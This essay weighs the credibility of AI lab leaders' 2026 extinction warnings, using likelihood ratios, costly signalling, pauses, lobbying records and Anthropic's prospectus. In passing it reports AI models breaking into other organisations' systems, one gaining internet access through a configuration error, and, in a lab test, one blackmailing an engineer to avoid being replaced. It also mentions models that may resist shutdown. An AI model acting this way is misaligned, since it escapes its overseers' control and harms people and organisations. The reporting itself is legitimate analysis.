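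In this formula, r is the correlation between the leaders' errors, but outsiders see only their opinions, so critics can misuse it by treating agreement as evidence of a high r. Two good thermometers in one room nearly always agree because both follow the temperature. If everyone with access to the newest models can see that they are dangerous, the leaders will agree, and their errors may still be unrelated. Measuring r would take many forecasts by the same people on questions whose answers are now known. Nobody has collected these for lab leaders, so the figure of 0.8 is only illustrative. The formula also assumes numerical estimates, whereas the leaders gave warnings. But the two-type model gives a similar result, with three leaders who share a motive providing about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

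### When everyone agrees

Unanimity can even weaken a case. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues examined police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out the criminal from a line of people. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They also assumed that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else in the line, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty.

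If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses at an identity parade raise the probability of guilt to about 94 per cent. It never reaches 95 per cent, because further unanimous witnesses lower it. By the same arithmetic, it is about 59 per cent after ten. Witnesses at a fair parade miss a guilty man nearly half the time, so ten identifications in a row suggest that something is wrong with the parade. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him.

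Shared motives have the same effect in the two-type model. If warning is in the leaders' interest, the likelihood ratio is 1.71 for two warnings, 1.68 for three and 1.31 for ten. It falls because ten strategic leaders would all warn 35 per cent of the time, while ten sincere ones would all recognize a real danger only 11 per cent of the time. A dissenter can therefore make the others' warnings more believable. If two of three leaders with the same motive warned and the third declined to, the ratio would be 1.85, higher than for three warnings, because strategic leaders would seldom decline. If their motives were independent, the third leader's refusal would instead lower the ratio to 0.80, and the listener should become slightly less worried than she was at the start.

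More agreement weakens the case for a danger only when honest speakers would often disagree about it. If sincere leaders recognized 95 per cent of real dangers, each new warning would still add evidence, even if the leaders shared a motive for giving it. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, and their agreement is not a sign of a plot. Finding the lab leaders' agreement suspicious means assuming that the danger is obscure enough for honest experts to miss or dispute. That assumption is reasonable for extinction, since well-informed people do disagree about it.

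### Who disagreed in September 2026

The AI industry was far from unanimous. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Jon Martindale (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wanted outside governance, while Huang of Nvidia called the safety worries "made up". President Trump and the Chinese authorities also dismissed the worries. In *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction by AI in a week when lab staff, US lawmakers and the EU were calling for limits.

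Martindale adds that supporters of open models were much less keen on such governance than the developers of the leading Western models. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay but Zuckerberg did not, and LeCun's long-standing doubts about language models conflict with one of the essay's premises.

These people have stakes of their own, but their stakes make the disagreement useful. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who can consult two biased experts in turn, both of whom know all the facts. A single expert withholds a lot of information. Consulting a second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If experts with opposite biases can answer each other in a longer debate, the decision maker may learn everything.

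The executive who wanted the public to overestimate a danger by 10 points shows why. A second executive who also wants an overestimate has no reason to correct him, but one who wants an underestimate does. The word "never" is too strong for real lab leaders, because it depends on both experts knowing everything. Altman may know things Amodei does not, so he can add facts even if he leans the same way. Still, an outsider worried about exaggeration learns more from asking Huang than from asking Musk.

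On the illustrative figures for a single speaker, a denial by someone who stands to lose by warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.66. Three warnings with a shared motive have a combined ratio of 1.68, so adding the denial gives 1.68 × 0.66 = 1.11, which raises a 10 per cent belief to about 11 per cent. If the three leaders' motives are independent, the belief rises to about 21 per cent.

But it would be wrong to multiply in another factor of 0.66 for each person who denies the danger, because their denials are correlated too. Trump telephoned Huang on stage about the proposal, and Sacks advised Trump on AI. An outsider who treats three lab leaders as little more than one source should treat these three men the same way.

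In Krishna and Morgan's model, the decision maker learns the most when each expert has to answer the other. Huang's phrase is too general to rebut much. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, so it was not made up. The prediction that similar agents could take over the internet within a year may well be wrong, but a critic would have to show that with an argument about what the agents can do and how well networks can resist them.

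### The sceptics inside the labs

*Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an article on the Albanian news site Mesazhi, describes BBC interviews with people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. The interviews concerned warnings from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Some replies were mocking, including a plain "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence.

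These sceptics are a better comparison for the worried staff than Huang, because some of them have worked on similar systems and perhaps had similar shareholdings. But they disagree with the lab leaders less than the mockery suggests. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Amodei does not say this is inevitable either, since he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company this summer, mainly argued that the warnings were old. He also named risks he does take seriously, such as users or hackers getting around a model's safety limits.

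Neither side's quotations show how common its view is. The BBC spoke to a handful of people, and those who supported Coxon in public chose to do so. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as TechCentral.ie reports. Senior employees know more about unreleased models, but they usually also own more shares, so the pattern could reflect either their knowledge or their financial stake. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at all the large companies, including those who do not work on safety, would be much better evidence than even a large number of posts.

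### Agreement without any strategy

Lab leaders could all be honest and still add little to one another's warnings. Suppose that an outsider somehow knew all three to be sincere. If each formed his own judgement, three warnings would have a ratio of 4³ = 64 and would raise a 10 per cent belief to 88 per cent. If all three relied on one shared judgement, so that they were always right or wrong together, the ratio would be 4, exactly as for one sincere speaker, and the belief would rise only to 31 per cent. If either case was equally likely, the ratio would be

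(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008) = 0.656 ÷ 0.104 = 6.3

which gives 41 per cent. The figure of 63 for leaders who share a motive to keep quiet has the same weakness, because it assumes that sincere leaders judge separately.

Experts often agree because they have seen the same evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* is about how a decision maker should combine opinions based on shared evidence. Suppose two analysts each study 100 incidents, and 80 of these are the same. Together they have studied 120 incidents, so a listener who counts 200 will be too confident. Everyone who wrote about AI risk in September had read about the swarm at Hugging Face, so the incident should not count again each time someone mentions it.

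The people at the different companies also know each other. A dozen employees told the New York Times that researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had discussed the risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Ghaffary. He once worked at OpenAI with Amodei and founded the research centre from which METR later separated, so his opinion, even if it is excellent, did not develop in isolation from theirs.

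After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying". Because the writer was addressing colleagues, the message makes it less likely that the staff's fear is a show for outsiders. It also suggests that they had been talking one another into a common view, or at least had heard the same arguments many times, so an outsider should lower her estimate of how many separate judgements they represent.

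Hiring and shared reading can have a similar effect. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, works in Anthropic's alignment division. People who have read about the risks and taken them seriously are more likely to apply to work there, so a survey of that division would find a lot of concern even if the risk were small. Surveying only people who joined a lab because they thought the danger was nonsense would be just as unwise. Goldman points out that a novice has more trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole field than one person's financial interest, and that researchers competing for money may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders.

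Shared funders are another possible cause. In Townhall, columnist Erick Erickson alleges that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's posts belonged to people whose groups received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving. He also says Coxon had a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so readers have particular reason to check it against original records. At least one detail is wrong. The column says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company announced in May 2021 that Tallinn led it and Moskovitz was one of several participants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends, so anyone can look up the groups.

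Even if the other allegations are accurate, they concern Coxon and the people who spread his posts. Townhall does not claim that Tallinn or Moskovitz paid Altman or Musk to agree. A funder can also make people sound alike without telling them what to say, by choosing those who already share his worries. An outsider who finds that five advocacy groups depend on one donor should therefore not count their statements as five independent opinions, but she should still judge any evidence they publish on its merits.

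## Checking whether the speaker bears a cost for the warning

The first mechanic could promise to pay the driver twice the price of the new pads if an independent inspector finds that the old ones were sound. This would be more convincing than finding two competitors who agree with him. An honest mechanic who judges wear well would seldom have to pay, but one who recommends new pads to everybody would lose money on most customers, so he would not make the offer.

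Economists call this a costly signal, an action whose drawbacks would deter someone who did not believe what it conveys. Michael Spence introduced the idea in his 1973 paper "Job Market Signaling". Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. If able people find a degree easier to earn, there may be a length of study that only they consider worthwhile. An employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies the same logic to economic sanctions. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so only a government that cares a great deal about an issue will accept that harm.

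### A delay that only a believer would choose

Suppose a lab leader can delay a model for three months to make it safer, and an accident would cost his company $10 billion. If he believes his own warnings, he might put the chance that the delay prevents an accident at 5 per cent, which makes it worth $500 million to him. If he doesn't, he might put it at 0.1 per cent, which makes it worth $10 million. Either way, the delay also earns him $100 million in good publicity. (All these figures are invented.)

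The leader who believes his warning will delay if it costs him less than $600 million in lost sales, and the one who doesn't will delay if it costs less than $110 million. A $50 million delay doesn't help us tell them apart, because both would choose it. A leader who chooses a $300 million delay must believe his warning. Neither would choose a $1 billion delay, so a leader who refuses one may still believe his warning.

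A sacrifice is evidence of what the leader believes, and only indirectly of the danger. In the two-type model, a warning from a leader who profits by it left the listener 22 per cent confident that he was sincere, and raised her belief in the danger from 10 to 14.7 per cent. Suppose that, among leaders who warn, 60 per cent of sincere ones but only 5 per cent of strategic ones would also make a particular sacrifice. If the leader makes it, her confidence in his sincerity should rise to 78 per cent and her belief in the danger to 26 per cent. No sacrifice can raise her belief in the danger above 30.8 per cent, the figure for a leader who is certainly sincere.

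An outsider can ask of any such act how much the speaker expected to lose, whether he could recover it, and whether he had another reason to act. Political scientists have studied the question of recovery closely. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on credibility in international politics, distinguishes costs that a sender incurs once and cannot recover, costs he can later recoup, costs he incurs in instalments, and costs he incurs only if he breaks a promise. Such a promise adds little credibility if he can withdraw it before the cost falls due.

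Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI companies and asks how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it implies. This is a problem with training pauses, since outsiders can't see a training run and a company could announce a pause that its engineers needed anyway. Rosenstock also points out that expensive signals may be incompatible with staying competitive. A leader may therefore have few ways to prove his sincerity without making his company less competitive.

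### Pauses and withheld releases

One early example, from before the public warnings, is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed the decision in an October 2023 brief on costly signals in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name. Anthropic had permanently given up the chance to be first, although nobody knew at the time how much that chance was worth.

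The pauses of 2026 were larger. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't quantify them. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said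 that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days.

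These pauses probably cost a great deal. OpenAI kept its researchers, data and chips, so it could make up some of the lost work, but it could not recover its position against competitors who kept training. The third question is awkward because a leader who dismissed the risk of extinction would probably have paused too. Any company whose software had broken into another business would want to fix the problem before prosecutors and customers asked why it had not. California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes.

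OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. This is harder to explain as ordinary damage control, because a company worried only about a leaky network could have fixed it and started the run. The hold suggests that some people in charge were worried about the model itself, though it lasted only weeks.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after a poor showing in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. Withholding a model can be very expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and OpenAI presumably also depends on new models. But the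 Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, which would make it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI can also recover much of the loss by selling a successor, and by November Mowshowitz was already anticipating version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its own models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, so it had much the same additional reasons to pause as OpenAI. The financial results don't show what the pause cost. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to weaker models and customers'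 complaints, and perhaps partly to the season.

Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice earlier in the year, when it refused to remove restrictions on military use of its models as the Trump administration wanted. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* recounts. That threatened its business with the government and government contractors. The refusal shows that Anthropic will risk money for a rule it has announced, which makes its other promises more credible. But the dispute was about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company could refuse on those issues without fearing that AI will cause human extinction.

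### OpenAI's delayed share listing

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman gave safety and alignment work as the reason and called it an "ill-advised moment" to list. This seems like a big sacrifice, because OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June and needs a great deal of capital.

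Later reports suggested other reasons for the delay. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion below its forecast. Yeni Şafak reported that the company planned to wait and see how investors received Anthropic. In December, World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion privately, after lowering its target from $30 billion. OpenAI had lost about $13.5 billion on its operations in the previous quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million. A company with those figures might well postpone a listing, and its chief executive would rather attribute the delay to caution than to weak sales.

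The delay may prove expensive. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI lost the most from Anthropic's listing. But a sacrifice is evidence of belief only to the extent that the speaker foresaw the cost, and Altman may have expected to lose little by waiting for a better moment. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. If it lists after its sales have recovered but before it has solved its safety problems, the commercial explanation will look more plausible than the one Altman gave.

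Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reports that all seven founders were among the sellers and that each held between 232 and 245 million shares. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. These sales don't show that the founders disbelieve their warnings, because people sell shares when they expect a disaster as well as when they expect a fad to pass. Amodei wrote in January that the founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, money will be a weaker motive for what they say, though power and standing could still influence them.

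### Resignations and forfeited shares

Employees have put their own money at risk more clearly than any chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares, as Alexander recounts. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing staff after the agreements became public, so he didn't lose the money. He could not have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he is right to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

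Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the listing. Alexander estimates that he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. He could not easily get that money back, unlike a company that delays a product. Both men did become well known, and Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his career now depends on the concern that made him leave. Still, few people who only wanted attention would give up that much money for it, and the two resignations are stronger evidence of sincere belief than anything the companies have done.

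It is much harder to infer from resignations what other employees believe. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September. If one in a hundred were alarmed enough to leave whatever the evidence showed, that would be 53 people, enough for a resignation in the news every week for a year. An outsider also can't tell whether those who stay are calm, are frightened but think they can do more good inside, or are waiting until they can sell their shares.

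### What the companies spend on computing

Cowen thinks spending on computing is the thing to watch. By that measure, the companies have not slowed down. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* puts the total at more than $800 billion, in agreements that run as late as 2045. The larger figure appears to include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.

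Many of these contracts would make a pause more expensive. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", in words that Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal. It has also agreed to pay Musk's company up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Two weeks in which those machines stood idle would waste about $1.4 billion. (Musk was therefore one of Anthropic's suppliers when he endorsed Amodei's essay, as well as a competitor.)

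These commitments are a costly signal that the leaders believe their technology will be powerful, but they don't show whether the leaders think it is dangerous. A company that privately thought its models would never amount to much would not promise to pay for a decade's worth of chips, so the spending counts against the theory that the leaders invented the technology's power for publicity. Anthropic needs the chips to serve its customers and test its safeguards, as well as to train stronger models. How it divides them among those uses would reveal more about its priorities than the total.

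Anthropic's safety policy also now demands less of the company. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge would have hurt Anthropic only if the company broke it or had to pause. It is now weaker evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it began to look expensive. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in a similar way, as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of Amodei's programme to bind the whole industry.

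### "If they believed it, they would stop"

A lab leader who believes the warnings may still have reason to keep building AI if competitors would carry on anyway. Many critics conclude from this record that the leaders do not believe their warnings, arguing that nobody who thought his product might kill everyone would keep making it. That argument would work if one company could remove the danger by stopping.

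Suppose that two companies lead the field, and that a leader who believes in the danger scores each outcome by its business points minus 1 point for each percentage point of catastrophic risk. He puts that risk at 20 per cent if both companies continue, 18 per cent if only one does, and 5 per cent if both stop. If he continues, he earns 10 business points when his rival also continues and 15 when the rival stops. If he stops, he earns 5 when the rival also stops and nothing when the rival continues. A leader who only pretends to believe in the danger earns the same business points but sees no risk, so he subtracts nothing. These numbers are illustrative.

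| What the leader does | If the rival continues | If the rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Believer continues | 10 − 20 = −10 | 15 − 18 = −3 |
| Believer stops | 0 − 18 = −18 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Pretender continues | 10 | 15 |
| Pretender stops | 0 | 5 |

If the rival continues, the believer and the pretender both do better by continuing. The believer continues despite his worry because stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 2 points and lose him 10 in business. Outsiders therefore can't tell which type a leader is by seeing him continue. If the rival stops, the believer also stops, because a payoff of 0 is better than −3, while the pretender continues and takes the whole market.

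Rosenstock calls this a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies can't afford better practices on their own. Amanda Askell and two colleagues made that argument in 2019 while working at OpenAI, so it too comes from interested parties, although anyone can check the reasoning. The day before Anthropic's listing, Altman made the same complaint at a New York Times conference: "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing." Brockman said there that access to computing power would increasingly decide which companies gained an advantage.

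The reply depends on the claim that stopping alone would change little. If stopping alone would cut the risk from 20 to below 10 per cent, the believer in the table should stop whatever his rival does. It could have that effect if the company had a long lead, since nobody else would be close to building the dangerous system, and Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for roughly that case. It could also have that effect if one company's dramatic halt persuaded a government to restrain the others. Each leader estimates these effects himself, and all of them benefit from concluding that their own restraint would be useless.

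Anthropic's leaders also cannot say that shareholders would dismiss them for slowing down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a trust without a financial interest elects most of the board. If the leaders race, they do so because they think it is right or profitable, or because their contracts and competitors make it hard to slow down.

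Asking for a joint slowdown isn't enough to distinguish a believer from a pretender. The pretender in the table prefers the race, but a company tired of paying for it might value a truce at 12 points instead of 5. It would then gladly sign an agreement and still gain by secretly breaking it, since racing alone is worth 15. A believer wants the truce to hold, so he should accept inspections that would catch him cheating. He could also publish the exact conditions under which he would stop, and negotiate computing contracts that let him buy less during an agreed slowdown.

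He could also spend more on safety research without needing anyone else's consent. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it. OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise, and outsiders had no way to check whether it was kept.

Both companies have done better with outside evaluators. OpenAI announced on 16 November that teams from METR and Apollo Research would evaluate its models, two months after Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment. This costs little money, but evaluators may find something that a company would rather hide. In October, METR and Redwood Research had already reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A company that was only pretending to be worried would want the right to stop evaluators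 from publishing, so outsiders should check who has final control over the reports.

### What the companies did about actual laws

Lobbying is a useful test because a law would also bind a company's competitors, so the company can support it without falling behind. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Alexander's estimate that safety regulations would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If he is right, support for such a law is weak evidence of fear, because it would cost the company little. Opposition is more revealing, since a leader who thinks his industry might destroy the world should accept a 2 per cent increase in training costs, unless he thinks the law is badly made.

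OpenAI's early record is poor. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose models like its own should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict legal duties. In May, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and signed the statement on extinction. That same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took that back within days. The high-risk category mostly concerned uses such as hiring and credit, though, so a person could fear extinction and still think the category was the wrong way to prevent it.

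That excuse does not apply to SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It would have required the developers of those models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them if their models did grave harm. OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had asked for a federal agency, but Congress was not about to create one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no law over a state law. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

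Musk's conduct matched his warnings on that occasion, Anthropic's matched in part, and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's amendments are open to two interpretations. They removed some of the provisions that would have burdened it most, but they also addressed real complaints about the drafting, and the company ended up favoring a bill that most of its industry was fighting.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's rules. Anthropic's endorsement is consistent with its public statements, but the law required little change from the company, which already published a framework of this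 kind. The endorsement also fits a strategy that a former congressional aide described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company gets its existing practices written into law. In January 2026 OpenAI did back a California ballot proposal on chatbots and children, which it drafted with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. That proposal concerned harm from products already on sale and had little to do with the catastrophes that Altman warns about.

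Greg Brockman and his wife were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and works against politicians who favour strict state laws on AI. The couple gave their own money rather than OpenAI's, but Brockman is OpenAI's president, and the donation is difficult to reconcile with Sam Altman's requests for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The gift backed the company's public position with money and annoyed an administration that was already hostile to it, but it was about 0.015 per cent of the $131 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June.

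The proposals of autumn 2026 have not yet met this test. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) includes a link summarizing columnist Michael Hiltzik's view that the system of regulation the big companies want is "tantamount to self-regulation". Amodei's principles do include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents such self-improvement in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and says it will lose to its rivals without it. A bill with a strict limit would therefore cost Anthropic much more than SB 53 did, and the company's lobbyists would have to tell legislators what numerical limit they could accept.

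## Comparing what the same people tell other audiences and said earlier

Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI to legislators, investors, customers and its own staff, and each audience rewards a different message. Outsiders can therefore compare what the same person says under different incentives. Reward is a poor explanation for a lab leader's claim if he also makes it to people who may punish him for it, or if he made it years before there was any reward.

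### What a second audience adds

In the two-type model, with the same illustrative inputs as before, one warning that benefits the leader raises a 10 per cent belief to 14.7 per cent. Suppose he then repeats the warning to a second audience. A sincere leader tells both audiences what he believes, and a strategic leader also repeats the warning if alarming both audiences benefits him. In that case, the second warning adds no evidence.

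If warning the second audience would hurt a strategic leader, he would warn it only 5 per cent of the time, and would therefore warn both audiences only 4.5 per cent of the time. The ratio for the pair of warnings is then (0.40 + 0.0225) ÷ (0.10 + 0.0225), or about 3.4, which raises the 10 per cent belief to about 28 per cent.

Sincere people also change their words to suit the listener. A surgeon describes an operation differently to a patient and to a colleague, and both descriptions can be honest. Outsiders should therefore compare leaders' claims about the likelihood, timing and severity of harm rather than their tone.

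It also matters which incentives differ between two statements. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. The sale was still ahead when Amodei published his September essay and when the company published its prospectus in October, so comparing the two cannot show what he would say with nothing to sell. But the essay was for the public and politicians, while the prospectus was for potential investors, who could sue if it misled them.

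### What Anthropic told investors

Two days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would handle it. Anthropic's disclosure became public on 26 October. It warned investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. In another passage, which the Los Angeles Times quotes, Anthropic wrote that it tries to reduce such risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

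Anthropic was more concrete about misaligned behaviour, telling investors that models could "resist shutdown", blackmail people to stay in operation, or break into other organizations' systems against the user's intention, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that a model that helps build its successor could pass on hard-to-detect flaws.

The passage on insurance is perhaps the most informative. Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer", and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Outsiders can ask insurers about that claim, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk and have no reason to favor an AI company.

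The prospectus and Amodei's essay largely agree on the kinds of danger. Both describe agents that act without permission and progress that outruns the company's ability to make new models safe. But the prospectus is less specific than Amodei has been about how likely these dangers are and how soon they could arrive. In the essay, Amodei worried about a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic told investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", but gave no date. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, while the prospectus's sentence about existential risk gives no number.

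Anthropic also distanced itself from the fear. It wrote that people had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk "both within our organization" and elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. An investor could take this to mean that a few employees worry. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's alignment division had put it more bluntly in September: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted by Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

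Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical matters. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also thinks AI is more dangerous than Amodei does, so he would find almost any prospectus too calm. But anyone can check his point about the wording, and Anthropic's phrase about concerns "within our organization" supports it. However, the founders' letter at the front of the prospectus names loss of control as one of four broad risks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), so investors could easily find that warning.

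Blackmail is a clearer case of softening. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic described it as something future systems might do, and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. But in May 2025, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned from fictional emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and no real person was harmed, so the company can defend calling real-world blackmail a future risk. But someone who read only Anthropic's description of that risk would not know that the behaviour had already appeared in the laboratory. Anthropic was more open about break-ins, and Hindustan Times reports that it cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example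 of what autonomy can lead to.

If Mowshowitz is right, his reading counts against the popular theory that Anthropic invented the danger to impress investors. A company doing that would presumably have emphasised the danger in the one document written for them. Anthropic's more cautious wording suggests that it expected fear to put buyers off. The comparison doesn't count against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to get favourable rules from legislators, because legislators were not the audience.

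### Why there are 93 pages of risks

Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. The law explains much of that length. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public relies more heavily on having warned its buyers.

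An unnecessary warning costs the company very little by comparison. In a made-up example, a lawyer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a danger will lead to a $10 billion claim. Omitting the warning has an expected cost of $10 million, while writing it takes a few hours. Buyers also seldom sue because a company made its shares sound riskier than they were.

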